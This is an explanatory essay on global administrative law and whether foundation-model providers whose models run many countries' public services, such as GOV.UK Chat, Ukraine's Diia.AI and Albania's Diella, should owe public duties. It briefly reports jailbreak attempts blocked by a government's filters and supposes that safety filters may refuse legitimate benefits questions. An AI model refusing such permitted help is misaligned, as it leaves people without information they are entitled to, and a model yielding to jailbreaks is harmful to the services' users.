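# Holding transnational AI providers accountable when their models mediate many countries' public services

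## What is global administrative law, and what does it ask of bodies that govern across borders?

Government agencies in many countries now use foundation models, large AI models trained for general use, to answer citizens, process files and support decisions. Each agency answers to its own public under its own law, but the provider, the company that develops the model and controls its versions, behaviour and terms of use, answers to its customers and shareholders. Schramm (2026), in *Infrastructural Ordering*, warns that companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind could come to decide large parts of global governance without meaningful public accountability. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations under Delaware law, which lets their directors weigh a stated public purpose alongside profit but gives the public of other countries no vote or claim.

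Global administrative law is a set of principles and mechanisms for making organisations that govern across borders answerable to the people they affect. Scholars at New York University began to describe it under that name in the early 2000s. Most of its tools come from domestic administrative law.

### Administrative law inside a state

Suppose a man applies for a disability benefit and the agency turns him down. Details differ between legal systems, but the agency generally has to let him submit medical evidence and answer whatever counts against him before it decides. It then has to give reasons, so the refusal letter names the rule and the facts that, in the official's view, fail to meet it. He can appeal to a tribunal or court that had no part in the decision and that can set it aside if the agency misread the statute or exceeded its powers. Without the reasons, he would not know whether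 to send another doctor's letter or dispute the meaning of the rule, and the tribunal would have little to examine.

Kingsbury, Krisch and colleagues (2005), in *Global Governance as Administration*, find that the national variations share a common core of notice and consultation, reasoned decisions, and review, often by a court. They say this core protects individuals against arbitrary or unauthorised power, as in the benefit case, and makes officials more responsive to the wider public, as when a ministry publishes a draft rule and has to consider the comments it receives.

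All of this depends on a chain in which a legislature passes a statute giving the agency its powers, and a court checks the agency against that statute. At the global level there is no such legislature and seldom a court with general authority. A foreign provider is usually outside the national chain too, even when its model summarised the man's medical file.

### The 2005 definition

Kingsbury, Krisch and Stewart (2005) launched the field with *The Emergence of Global Administrative Law*. They defined global administrative law as "the mechanisms, principles, practices, and supporting social understandings" that affect the accountability of global administrative bodies. In particular, these hold the bodies to adequate standards of transparency, participation, reasoned decision and legality, and provide effective review of their rules and decisions. Their definition of administration covers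 rulemaking, decisions on individual cases and the routine management of regulatory schemes, which is nearly everything except treaty-making and simple dispute settlement.

Kingsbury and colleagues had noticed a shift in where governments make rules. Because bank failures, pollution and money-laundering cross borders, states had set up treaty organisations and looser networks of officials to deal with them, and those bodies then filled in much of the detail. The traditional defence of this arrangement was that global bodies answer to states, and states answer to their voters and courts. Kingsbury and colleagues thought this defence was no longer credible. Some global bodies had too much discretion to count as mere agents of states. National regulators were also often applying standards that a global body had already set, so checking only the national regulator left the global body's decision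 unchecked.

Two kinds of response to this accountability deficit were already under way, which is why the law was called "emerging". In the bottom-up approach, national courts and legislatures extend domestic administrative law to global decisions. In the top-down approach, global bodies create their own hearings, comment procedures and review panels. Under the bottom-up approach, separate national controls can place conflicting demands on a global body, and the controls of powerful states have more influence than those of weak ones. The top-down approach needs the consent of powerful states and firms, which tend to distrust strong legal rules because they reduce their discretion.

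The authors sorted global administration into five types, which often overlap in practice:

1. Formal international organisations. The United Nations Security Council and its committees keep lists of people whose assets states must freeze.
2. Networks of national regulators. The Basel Committee brings central bankers together to agree on matters such as how much capital banks should hold. No treaty underlies it and its agreements do not bind in law, yet they can be highly effective.
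3. Distributed administration, in which national regulators carry out a global scheme or take decisions on matters of foreign concern. An environmental regulator that enforces greenhouse gas limits under a treaty is acting for its own state and for the treaty regime at once.
4. Hybrid bodies that combine governments and private actors. ICANN, which oversees the internet's names and addresses, began as a non-governmental body and later gave governments considerable powers through an advisory committee.
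5. Private bodies with regulatory functions. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) had by 2005 adopted more than 13,000 standards for products and processes, and treaty bodies such as the World Trade Organization (WTO) draw on them.

The authors were most hesitant about including private bodies. National law tends to treat a private standard-setter as a club unless the state has expressly delegated power to it. Such a body can matter much more across borders, where public institutions are scarce, so the authors "cautiously" proposed extending the margins of the field to include private bodies with "transnational governance functions of particular public significance". Whether a company that sells access to a model fits that description is an open question.

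### What each tool is for

Transparency means that outsiders can find out what a body has decided, under which rules and on what information. The other tools depend on it, because people cannot comment on a draft they have not seen or appeal against a decision they have not heard of. Transparency also has some force on its own, because it exposes decisions to the public and to professional peers. By 2005 the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the WTO were all releasing more internal documents after criticism of their secrecy.

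Participation lets people affected by a decision present their views and information before the body acts. In an individual case, they get a hearing. For a general rule, the body usually publishes a draft, invites comments and considers them, a process known as notice and comment. The WTO's 1998 Shrimp–Turtle ruling applied the idea between states. The United States had restricted shrimp imports from countries that did not meet its requirements for protecting sea turtles. The Appellate Body objected that the United States had given the exporting countries no formal opportunity to be heard or to answer the arguments against them. Kingsbury and colleagues found rights to take part in general rulemaking in only a limited number of places.

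Reason-giving is the duty to state the grounds of a rule or decision, including a response to the main objections. Those affected and any reviewer can then challenge or assess the grounds. In 2005, reason-giving was the least developed of the tools as applied to general rules. An exception was the Basel Committee, which posted drafts of its new capital requirements online, took comments and gave reasons as it revised them.

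Legality requires a body to stay within its powers and to follow its own rules and any higher law that binds it. This gives whoever delegated the power some control over its use, and lets affected people appeal to rules instead of relying on the body's goodwill. Courts in some systems also apply substantive tests such as proportionality, which forbids measures that burden people more than their aim justifies. Legality is harder to apply to a body that nobody delegated power to. If a company writes its own rules and no statute covers the matter, the test may only be whether the company followed those rules.

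Review means that a body independent of the decision-maker examines a decision and has some power to have it changed. Without review, compliance with the other duties depends largely on good faith. Global review bodies can be much weaker than courts. The World Bank's Inspection Panel hears complaints from people affected by Bank-funded projects, but as Kingsbury and colleagues described it in 2005, it could only report and recommend, not halt a project. It also judged the Bank against the Bank's own policies rather than international law in general.

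Stewart, one of the three authors, later argued in *Addressing Problems of Disregard in Global Regulatory Governance* (2014) that most of these tools are not accountability. He uses the word only for arrangements in which an identifiable person can demand an account from an identified decision-maker, evaluate the conduct, and impose a sanction or obtain a remedy. Elections, hierarchy, supervision, control of funds and enforceable legal rights qualify, but transparency, reason-giving and participation without a vote do not. He still values these last three as ways of getting a body to take people's interests seriously.

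He is strict because of a problem he calls disregard, the unjustified neglect by global regulators of the interests of weaker groups. Powerful states and well-organised industries tend to hold the votes and the funds, while poorly organised groups and vulnerable individuals mostly hold neither and fare worst from the decisions. The distinction matters for AI providers because disclosure is the easiest of these duties for a company to accept. A provider's investors and large customers can withhold money from it. The man who was refused a benefit has no comparable power unless some law gives him a right against the company, and more disclosure does not give him that right.

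### Whether it is law

No treaty codifies global administrative law, and much of it consists of procedures that bodies adopted voluntarily. Legal theorists have steadily criticised it for this, and Kingsbury (2020) reviews their criticism in *Frontiers of Global Administrative Law in the 2020s*. Alexander Somek objected that if a process produces nothing legally binding, one can equally describe it as conduct the law permits. Liam Murphy argued that the word "law" marks norms that it would be proper to enforce where enforcement is feasible. He sees this as the reason to want a global administrative law and not merely good ethics inside international organisations.

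In 2005 global administrative law was "emerging", and Kingsbury admits that fifteen years is a long time to emerge. He argues in its defence that the practice exists, that it carries legal values into places that otherwise lack them, and that people have agreed on procedures without agreeing on why they are justified. This explains persuasively why the field is useful, but it does not turn a norm into an obligation. An AI provider's duty to consult or to give reasons must still come from a specific source, such as a statute, a contract, a court or the company's own commitment.

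### Why bodies adopt these procedures

Kingsbury describes the spread of these norms as an unplanned accumulation of separate decisions by courts, regulators, firms and campaigners, each with their own motives. Usually a body wants something that another actor controls, and that actor examines the body's procedures before granting it. For example, a national regulator deciding whether to recognise a global standard may give weight to how the standard-setter made it. International sports bodies had to persuade national courts that their doping decisions met due process standards before the courts would recognise those decisions.

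Similarly, the World Bank attached conditions on transparency and procedure to its loans, and governments that depended on the loans reorganised their administrations to meet them. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development was protecting its reputation when it opened up parts of its rulemaking after a proposed Multilateral Agreement on Investment failed amid public opposition.

Powerful groups sometimes demand procedures too. Pharmaceutical companies won detailed procedural requirements in the WTO's 1994 agreement on intellectual property, because these protected their patents and constrained governments and some competitors. Environmental groups used the same technique for different ends in the Aarhus Convention of 1998, which obliges states to give the public access to environmental information and a say in decisions. Kingsbury and colleagues report a hypothesis from the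 legal scholar Eyal Benvenisti that powerful states resist such mechanisms unless they expect them to further their own views and interests.

A body can also have good reasons to refuse such procedures, which take time and money and reduce room for negotiation. Kingsbury thinks formal participation and review may be unnecessary, even harmful, where a body only sets technical standards that help firms work together and few outsiders are made worse off. The case for them is far stronger where a scheme may impose serious deprivations on individuals or groups, which can include refusing them a public benefit.

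Critics from developing countries have long called the promise of participation illusory, since their civil society groups lack the staff and money to use the procedures and business interests outmatch them. The field's founders, Kingsbury and colleagues, acknowledged in 2005 that their models were European and American, and that most proposals at the time would make global bodies more accountable to Northern populations and market actors. The account of why bodies adopt procedures suggests a similar bias. If a provider consults and explains itself to those it depends on, its largest customers and its home state will come first. A small host state whose public services rely on a foreign provider has much less leverage.

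### After 2015

The idea of global administrative law took hold in unusually favourable conditions. International institutions multiplied after the Cold War, under American dominance and with European support. The asset freezes that followed the attacks of 11 September 2001 provoked litigation over due process. The financial crisis of 2008–09 brought more cross-border economic regulation and demands to make it more open. Development policy was turning towards accountable government, and reformers in some poorer countries found the norms useful at home.

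By Kingsbury's account, several of these drivers had weakened by about 2015. Hardly any national politicians still championed "global governance", which many people had come to associate with American self-interest, rule by experts and rising inequality. Donald Trump campaigned in 2016 against the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement among twelve states. His administration then withdrew from the Paris climate agreement and obstructed appointments to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had decided Shrimp–Turtle. Power was also shifting to Asia from the North Atlantic states whose legal habits the field reflected. Existing institutions mostly kept their procedures, but governments created few new institutions, and Kingsbury expected private governance to grow in their place.

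Digital technology presented a different obstacle. Kingsbury wrote that scholars in the field had gained only "limited purchase" on outputs that have regulatory effects without taking the form of regulation, such as ranked indicators, forecasting models, no-fly lists and algorithms. The benefit case suggests that this is because the duties to hear, explain and review attach to things like a refusal letter, which has a date, a text and an official behind it. When a model starts summarising medical files differently, people outside the company may have nothing comparable to point to. Kingsbury called the global regulation of what Silicon Valley companies produce "ephemeral" and often out of line with both the technology and its effects.

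One approach he proposed was to treat such systems as infrastructure and ask who builds, maintains and depends on them. Schramm has since applied that approach to foundation models and finds a mismatch in the existing law. Legal and economic accountability works through words addressed to someone, such as a company director, but the design of infrastructure limits what people can do, often without anyone issuing a command that a court or a complainant could point to.

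## How do a few companies' models come to sit inside many governments' services, and what do those companies decide?

Kingsbury suggested asking who builds a system, who maintains it and who depends on it. These questions apply to GOV.UK Chat, an assistant that answers questions about British government services such as tax, benefits and visas. The Government Digital Service, which develops the government's website, built it and ran two public pilots in which more than 10,000 people asked about 26,000 questions. According to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the latest version runs on Claude, a family of foundation models from the American company Anthropic. The office uses Claude through Bedrock, a platform on which Amazon sells access to models. When a parent asks how to apply for free childcare, Claude writes the answer.

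### Who controls what along the chain

Anthropic, as the provider, decides how it trains Claude, which versions it releases and withdraws, and what customers may do with them. Amazon acts as the integrator, the cloud company or contractor that connects a model to an agency's system. It runs the platform and chooses which models to offer. An agency that buys this way usually contracts with the cloud company and may have no agreement with the provider.

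The Government Digital Service still controls a good deal. It restricts the assistant to guidance published on GOV.UK, so questions outside that guidance get no answer. It added a feature that asks users to clarify ambiguous questions, and it built its own filters against "jailbreaks", attempts to trick the model into an inappropriate or harmful response. It also tested several models, including open-source ones, and chose the most accurate one that responded quickly enough. The service reports that its assistant scores higher on questions about government than widely used consumer assistants do, so part of the quality probably comes from the agency's own work. Users can follow a link to check an answer against the official page, but they can't choose the model.

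Other governments have arranged the chain differently. In Ukraine, Google supplies both the model and the cloud platform. In Albania, a state agency built the national assistant on OpenAI models it accessed through Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the service depends on two American companies. OpenAI plans to reach German agencies through the software company SAP and its Delos cloud. Estonian schools use a version of ChatGPT itself, with no integrator. A government that adopts a finished product like this can adjust fewer settings than one that builds an assistant around a model.

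Some governments also insist on keeping data or computing within their borders. An entry in the OECD's catalogue of national AI policies describes Ukraine's assistant as running partly on local machines and partly in Google's cloud, with data from state registries staying on the local machines. Abu Dhabi runs OpenAI's models on chips in data centres inside the United Arab Emirates. Such arrangements limit who can read or seize the data, but they do not give the government control over how the provider trains the model or when the provider replaces it.

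### What governments use the models for

Many governments have bought the models as office tools for their own staff. OpenAI says more than a million American public servants use ChatGPT, 정 (2026) reports in *오픈AI, 美 정부기관에 AI 모델 50% 할인 공급키로*. California signed up its state and local workforce on 4 December 2026, and Chile agreed in November to explore using OpenAI's models in its science ministry's paperwork. In Britain, a tool named Consult sorts public responses to government consultations. It runs on OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm*.

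Staff tools may not be the least worrying use, even though an official reads the output before anything happens. If Consult's model files an objection to a draft rule under the wrong heading, officials may never weigh it, and the person who wrote it will not find out.

A second use is assistants that talk directly to the public, of which GOV.UK Chat is the best documented. In March 2026 the Government Digital Service said it would open the assistant to everyone with the GOV.UK app and later test it across the website. In January 2026 Anthropic won a government selection process to build a separate assistant for people looking for work (Tarre, 2026, *Anthropic to build Claude-powered AI assistant for GOV.UK*). Anthropic says it will give tailored career advice, remember earlier conversations if the user allows it, and guide people through government processes. Anthropic's engineers are to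 work alongside civil servants so that the government can eventually maintain the system itself. The government would then depend less on Anthropic's staff, but it would still depend on its model.

Albania's National Agency for Information Society launched an assistant called Diella in January 2025 on e-Albania, the country's public service portal. GovInsider's *Using bits and bytes to fight corruption* traces it to Azure OpenAI and Microsoft's own models. SeeNews reported that the agency's director had also described an earlier assistant on the portal as a product of Azure OpenAI. By September 2025, Diella had helped users with about a million inquiries and documents, according to Fortune (2025).

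That month Prime Minister Edi Rama named Diella a cabinet minister and said it would eventually handle all government procurement decisions. A month later, the portal still showed an avatar that greeted users with simple answers, according to DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025), so the title of minister is a poor guide to what the model did.

Ukraine's Diia.AI is one of the few announced systems that come close to a person's entitlements. It is the assistant on Diia, the state's portal and app for public services, and it runs on Google's Gemini, as the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine and Google announced in the ministry's *Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development* (2025). Its first service was an income certificate. On 14 May 2026 the ministry brought the assistant to the mobile app and added residency certificates for adults and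 children, notices of traffic fines, and links to pay them. The ministry's *Diia.AI on mobile* (2026) describes it as an agent that completes a task for the user, although the ministry still classed it as an open test.

According to the ministry, Gemini works out what a person is asking for and selects the service. The ministry does not mention the model judging whether someone qualifies. But people may need proof of income or residence for a claim at another office, and that claim could be delayed if Gemini misreads their request.

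Abu Dhabi's pilot is closer to an administrative decision. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*, reported that the emirate's government signed an agreement with OpenAI on 2 November 2026 to use its models to check applications for permits and certificates against official rules. The system was already in use for food imports. According to the government, each assessment can be traced to the rule behind it, and officials make the final decision. The link to a rule gives an importer something definite to dispute. Leaving the final decision to officials protects the importer less if they approve whatever the model recommends, and only a record of how often they overrule it would show whether they do.

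Schools are a separate case from assistants and entitlements. OpenAI (2026) reported in January that ChatGPT Edu, its version for education, had reached more than 30,000 students, teachers and researchers in Estonia during its first year. *Estonia gives high school students free ChatGPT access in pilot program* (Shah, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that nearly 20,000 pupils in the tenth and eleventh grades had free access to chatbots by June. Estonia worked with OpenAI and Google on versions of ChatGPT and Gemini that guide pupils through a problem instead of giving them the answer. So a country of well under two million people got two of the largest providers to change how their products behave. It had something to offer in return, since OpenAI reportedly sees Estonia as the first step towards secondary schools in other countries.

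The number of governments with ties to OpenAI depends on which ties one counts. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026) lists eleven countries in OpenAI for Countries, the company's programme of national partnerships, as of January: Argentina, Australia, Estonia, Germany, Greece, Ireland, Italy, Norway, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. OpenAI (2026) announced a partnership with Singapore in May, and Chile followed in November. The total reaches eighteen if one also counts four more countries from the company's education programme (Jordan, Kazakhstan, Slovakia, and Trinidad and Tobago) and Malta, which agreed in May to give its citizens free ChatGPT Plus.

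Not all of OpenAI's eighteen country deals put its models into public services. When there were eleven deals, RTÉ reported that each had a different structure. Norway's focuses on a data centre and Ireland's on small businesses and company founders, while Germany's aims to put models into government agencies. Governments also deal with more than one provider. Britain, for example, uses Anthropic's model for GOV.UK Chat and OpenAI's for Consult. But each service tends to depend on one model at a time, so the choices of that model's provider affect it.

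### What the provider decides

A provider can change a public service in another country through its rules for model behaviour, safety filters, model versions, usage policies, prices and choice of which countries to serve. The agency has some power to offset most of these, but that power varies.

A provider's behaviour rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec or Anthropic's constitution for Claude, set out how its model should act. The provider trains the model to follow these rules, so they are more like built-in dispositions than instructions an agency can edit. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI says that the Model Spec applies wherever it deploys its models and limits what local partners can change. It adds that in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, localisation may affect language or tone but not the substance or balance of the facts. If a national law forces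 it to leave something out, it promises to tell the user what type of information is missing and why.

This can protect people from their own government. If OpenAI keeps its word, it would refuse a ministry that wanted ChatGPT to repeat the official line on a disputed election. But it also means that an American company decides what counts as a balanced account of another country's affairs. OpenAI's commitments on balance and on flagging omissions also do not cover everything built on its models. A government that builds its own assistant on them, as Albania did, supplies the product itself and would have to make its own promise to users about what the assistant leaves out.

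Safety filters block some questions or answers. The provider trains the model to refuse certain requests, the cloud company may screen traffic, and the agency can add its own checks. Ukraine passes every query through a filter for harmful or suspicious content. The Government Digital Service counted 508 jailbreak attempts in its pilots and says its safeguards stopped all of them. Filters can also stop legitimate questions. Someone asking about benefits after domestic violence might get no answer, and neither that person nor the agency might know which company's filter was responsible.

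Providers release new models quickly. OpenAI's education programme offered GPT-5.2 in January 2026, and by September the company's newest model was GPT-6 Astra. An agency that builds its own assistant can often stay on a fixed version for a while, whereas people using a finished product such as ChatGPT get whichever version the provider is running. When a provider retires an old version, the agency has to switch by the provider's date, even if it hasn't finished testing the replacement.

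New versions of a model often perform better. The Government Digital Service measured the accuracy of GOV.UK Chat's answers at 76% in its earliest benchmark and 90% in its latest. Subject experts and automated tools passed an answer only if it met all the standards of published guidance, so many of the failures were incomplete answers rather than false ones. The Service credits both advances in the underlying models and the work of its own data scientists. If its own changes did no harm, newer models contributed at most 14 points, but the total gain does not isolate the effect of any single upgrade. An assistant's quality can still change substantially while its name and purpose stay the same.

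The improvement also brought slower replies, which the office did not choose. It found the latest frontier models more powerful but slower than earlier ones, and its assistant took 10.7 seconds on average to answer. Users were more satisfied when the office simulated faster replies. The office kept the slower model because it puts accuracy first, but another agency might reasonably have preferred speed.

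Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model. OpenAI says its firm limits, which include bans on mass surveillance and "targeted or scaled exclusion", apply to all deployments, including those with governments. These bans can be hard to apply. A welfare ministry might use a model to flag claims for investigation, and the flags might fall mostly on one minority. The country's courts would decide whether that amounts to scaled exclusion under national law, but OpenAI would also decide under its own policy, and it could act without waiting for a court. Providers can also rewrite these policies, and Anthropic published a new version of its own in 2026.

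The provider also decides which countries it serves and which governments get closer attention, such as engineers on site or an adapted model. That choice is not purely commercial. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI for Chile aims to train civil servants and back startups* that a US Commerce Department programme to promote American AI abroad backs the Chilean agreement. A provider can also withdraw from a country, and its home state may be able to order it to do so.

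The simplest way for a company to get its models into government services is to charge little at first. OpenAI sold access to US federal agencies for a dollar a year from August 2025, then replaced that pilot with a contract at half its commercial prices from October 2026. Competitors had offered similar or lower introductory prices. By the time such an offer ends, an agency may have retrained its staff and rebuilt its procedures around the tool, which makes leaving expensive.

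### One update in three countries

In this invented example, agencies in three countries run benefits advice assistants on the same version of one provider's model. All three move to an update in the same month. The new version is faster and better at most tasks but slightly worse at reading eligibility rules, and the share of answers with wrong benefit advice rises from 2% to 3% in each country.

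| Country | Queries a month | Wrong answers at 2% | Wrong answers at 3% | Extra wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200,000 | 4,000 | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| B | 50,000 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 500 |
| C | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | 30,000 | 10,000 |
| Total | 1,250,000 | 25,000 | 37,500 | 12,500 |

No single agency sees all 12,500. The agency in country B would have to find 500 extra errors among 50,000 answers that all look as fluent as before. It could check a sample, but to have an 80% chance of telling a 3% error rate from a 2% one, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would need to check about 3,800 answers from before the update and as many from after it. Someone who knows the country's benefit law would have to read them.

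For comparison, the Government Digital Service reviewed the answers to 1,338 questions in its pilot on the GOV.UK app. An agency checking that many answers before and after the update would expect to find about 27 errors before and about 40 after. A gap that wide would appear by chance roughly one time in ten even if the model had not changed, so a cautious official might well dismiss it. Three agencies that each checked 1,338 answers and pooled the results would have just over 4,000 for each period, which is enough to distinguish the increase from chance. They would first have to know that they were using the same model and had changed version in the same month.

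The provider knows about the update and can see that many customers have moved to it. But it doesn't have each country's benefit rules, so it can't tell a wrong answer from a right one. It may also have no right to read the conversations, for good privacy reasons. The knowledge needed to spot the problem is therefore split between the company and three governments, and none of them has an obvious reason to start asking.

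In practice, agencies upgrade at different times, the model may do worse in one language than another, and an agency that restricts its assistant to official guidance, as the British one does, might avoid some of the errors. Some wrong answers also do no harm, because people check the official page or ring a call centre.

Others act on what they read. The man whose disability claim an agency rejected at least had a letter giving reasons and a tribunal he could appeal to. If the assistant wrongly tells a woman in country B that she earns too much to qualify, she may never apply, and the agency then makes no decision for her to appeal.

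## Can a model provider be treated as a body that global administrative law governs?

The woman in country B has no decision from her benefits agency to appeal, so she might turn to the company whose update produced the wrong answer. Global administrative law would help her only if it covers such companies. In 2005 Kingsbury and colleagues included private regulatory bodies only if they had "transnational governance functions of particular public significance". One of their examples, ISO, exists to write standards for others to follow, whereas a provider exists to sell access to a model.

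### The 2005 wording applied to a provider

A provider easily counts as transnational, since it trains a model in one country and the model answers people in many others. Public significance depends on how the model is used, and is high when it reads disability claims but low when it tidies a ministry's emails.

The terms "regulatory" and "governance" are hard to apply to model providers. In *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, Abiri (2026) argues that providers do govern, because the "constitutions" and safety layers they write for their models set conditions on speech and access around the world without authorisation from any political community. A sceptic could answer that every manufacturer's design restricts its customers. For example, a carmaker that caps the top speed of its cars affects drivers in many countries but is not considered a regulator.

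The carmaker comparison works for only part of what a provider does. A usage policy is a written, general rule, and a customer can lose access as a penalty for breaking it. Behaviour rules are also written and general, and OpenAI limits how far its local partners can depart from them. Both look more like the rulebook of a sports federation, which athletes must accept by contract before they can compete, than like a speed limiter.

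Kingsbury finds a stronger case for treating a body's output as law where someone could revisit the decision and hold its makers to account, which gives a more exact way to sort a provider's actions. An outside panel could reconsider a change to a usage policy or the suspension of an agency's account. If a new model version turned out slightly worse at reading eligibility rules, the panel would have less to revisit, because nobody at the company decided on that outcome. The panel could examine the decision to release the model and the testing behind it, but that would be closer to a product safety inquiry than to an appeal.

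An agency also differs from the local bodies that carry out a global regulator's decisions. The International Olympic Committee recognises one national committee in each country, which applies Olympic rules there, whereas a benefits office uses the provider's model to apply its own country's statute. But Kingsbury's explanation of how global bodies control local ones still applies to providers and agencies. Control depends on leverage, and a global body has most leverage when it is the dominant supplier of something the local body needs and can't get elsewhere. Whether a provider has that kind of leverage over an agency matters more than whether it calls itself a regulator.

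### Providers as operators of infrastructure

Schramm argues from this kind of dependence that the study of global governance should include providers. He counts a system as infrastructure if others depend on it, often across several areas of life, if they cannot easily replace it, and if its technical design limits what they can do on a global scale, without anyone having to state a rule. He excludes large firms whose customers can leave, such as an online shop, even if it matters a great deal to the economy. He says foundation models "approach" infrastructural status when other people's ability to act comes to depend on continued access to them.

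Schramm's opening example is Starlink, the satellite internet service of SpaceX, an American company that Elon Musk controls. In autumn 2022 Ukrainian forces were preparing to attack Russian positions in Crimea with aircraft and drones coordinated through Starlink, but they had no connection in some areas of the front. Schramm writes in his main text that Musk had in effect switched the service off, without consultation or a government order. In a footnote he adds that Musk later indicated he had instead declined to activate it over parts of Crimea. Schramm calls the exact sequence "murky" and treats the difference as secondary, because either way one man decided alone and answered to nobody.

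The difference matters in administrative law because courts in many systems protect people more strongly when an authority withdraws something they already have than when it refuses them something new. An agency that lost its model mid-contract would have a better complaint than a country the provider had never agreed to serve.

Starlink is also unusually hard to replace. By March 2025, SpaceX had launched about half of all satellites ever deployed. An agency looking for a model, by contrast, can choose among several companies, and Schramm accepts that industries with lower barriers to entry than space may stay more competitive.

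Schramm's evidence about foundation models comes from the US military. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, and in early 2026 the Pentagon designated the company a supply chain risk. Schramm reports that American forces still used Claude in that year's attacks on Iran because they could not promptly replace it. If the US military couldn't switch quickly, a small welfare ministry probably couldn't either. But OpenAI apparently stepped in quickly, so the Pentagon did have an alternative supplier. The episode is good evidence that switching is slow, but only weak evidence that it is impossible.

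Dependence matters in Schramm's argument because the law still treats these companies mainly as market participants. He points out that the usual checks on market participants (competition, consumer choice and corporate governance) assume that customers can discipline a company by leaving it. The woman in country B is not the provider's customer, so she cannot do this. Her agency could leave, but it may never find out that she got a wrong answer.

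Being classed as private has also protected powerful companies in the past. The East India Company governed territory and ran its own army. Its executives wondered whether it was sovereign, yet they said it was private when people demanded justice from it. Schramm thinks today's providers remain businesses in culture and purpose, so he doesn't see them as turning into states. But he thinks they fit neither category, state or private business, and he calls for new institutions, which he describes only in outline.

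### The provider as a vendor

The argument against including model providers in global administrative law starts with the public agency, which acts under statute and is subject to review by the courts. The Government Digital Service chose the model for GOV.UK Chat and limited what it can answer. On this view, the provider is a supplier, much like the firm that prints the refusal letters, and the agency is the only administrator. Treating the provider as a public authority could even weaken accountability, because officials could tell a claimant to take the matter up with the company. Any duties on providers would therefore have to be additional to the agency's own.

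Agencies can also leave a model provider more easily than the Ukrainian army could leave its supplier. An agency that buys through a cloud platform can often change models without changing platform, send different tasks to different models, or keep a second model tested and ready. Open-weight models, whose developers publish the trained parameters so that anyone can run a copy, reduce dependence further. A government that runs its own copy can keep the same version for as long as it likes, and the developer cannot switch it off. But the copy still reflects the developer's training choices, and the government must find the computers and engineers to run it. It also misses the improvements in newer models unless it tests and installs them itself.

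In *States as Gatekeepers in Global Governance*, Daugirdas doubts that companies are displacing states. She argues that private actors take part in global governance only when states let them, and that states can withdraw that permission. Her example is the International Accounting Standards Board, which professional associations in ten countries set up. By 2010 more than a hundred countries had adopted its financial reporting standards. As adoption spread, critics objected that the board had no place for non-commercial interests, and the creation of a state-controlled Monitoring Board turned the private body into a public-private hybrid.

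Developing states have acted too, leading the effort to adopt rules on how the World Health Organization deals with private actors. By 2012 the Gates Foundation was contributing more to the organisation than any member state except the United States, mostly for projects the foundation had chosen.

Daugirdas also reads the Pentagon dispute as proof that governments are in charge. In her view, the administration was willing to seriously harm a leading AI company rather than let it set policy. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, told the press that Anthropic did not get to "make the rules".

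Her reading and Schramm's are compatible, since the government could punish the company and still need its model. But that government was Anthropic's home state, and Albania or Estonia could not do comparable damage. Host states also have no standing inside a provider, whereas the developing states at the World Health Organization were members of the body they wanted to change. The accounting board gained its Monitoring Board only after its standards had spread widely, which suggests that a private body can govern for some time before states take control of it.

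Daugirdas also cites a World Trade Organization count of economies with at least one AI-related intellectual property policy, which rose from 41 in 2017 to 140 in 2024. A country can have such a policy and still have no influence over how a foreign model treats its citizens.

### A staff chatbot and an entitlement system

Schramm borrows from the sociologists Susan Leigh Star and Karen Ruhleder the idea that whether something is infrastructure depends on how people relate to it. A cook relies on the water system to make dinner, while a city planner treats it as a variable in a calculation. By the same reasoning, one model can be infrastructure for one agency and a convenience for another.

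In one hypothetical case, civil servants in a ministry use a model to draft letters and summarise reports. In another, a benefits agency uses the same model to read each claim file, extract the medical and income facts, and recommend an award or a refusal for an official to confirm. Among announced systems, Abu Dhabi's permit checks come closest to the second case.

| Schramm's element | Staff chatbot | Entitlement system |
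|---|---|---|
| Systemic dependence | If it fails, officials write for themselves and lose time | If it fails, claims pile up unless the agency has kept enough trained caseworkers |
| Switching costs | A new contract and some retraining | New tests against every eligibility rule and in every language of the service |
| Constraint through design | An official can rewrite a bad draft | A medical fact that the model leaves out may never reach the official |

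The staff chatbot comes nowhere near his definition. Other staff tools might come nearer, such as Britain's Consult, which sorts the public's objections.

The entitlement system clearly involves high switching costs and constraint through design. Systemic dependence is less certain, because Schramm means dependence across society, and a single agency's claims are only a small part of that. Establishing it would require adding up the agencies, hospitals and firms in many countries that rely on the same provider, and no single agency has that information.

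The 2005 definition also leads to different answers for the two uses because it refers to a body's functions, so a company could owe public duties for some functions but not others. A provider as a whole is therefore not a body that global administrative law governs, but some of its decisions are close enough to administration to justify similar duties. Where a model helps determine whether people receive what the law entitles them to, the clearest candidates are decisions to retire a version, change what the model will refuse, or suspend an account.

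Someone would still have to tell the provider which uses those are, because the ministry and the benefits agency may run the same version through the same cloud company, and the provider may see no difference between them. A duty to give long notice before retiring a version, for instance, would work only if agencies declared their entitlement systems in advance. Agencies also create some of the dependence themselves, and the provider shouldn't bear all the blame when one dismisses its caseworkers and never tests a second model.

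### Would such duties be law?

Alexander Somek objects that a process with no binding result is merely conduct the law permits. His objection would be especially strong if a provider promised to consult the public before changing the rules for how its models behave. The company may consult anyone it likes, and it may stop unless a contract or statute requires it to continue.

Kingsbury gave his fullest answer to this question in 2009. He treated law as social fact, identified by the sources that people in a legal order recognise. He also required what he called "publicness", meaning that law must consider the whole relevant public and address all of it. He listed legality, rationality, proportionality and some human rights among the relevant principles.

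Even sympathetic readers thought this departed from legal positivism, the view that a norm is law because of its sources, not its merits. Paul Craig, for instance, accepts that global administrative law can be law, but only on a non-positivist account. Another reply to Kingsbury, *The concept of 'law' in global administrative law*, makes the broader point that norms without state consent face challenges to both their legality and their legitimacy.

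Kingsbury applied publicness to public entities, and a model provider is not one. Applying it to a provider would require showing that the company's role in public services makes it public enough, which raises the dispute over dependence again.

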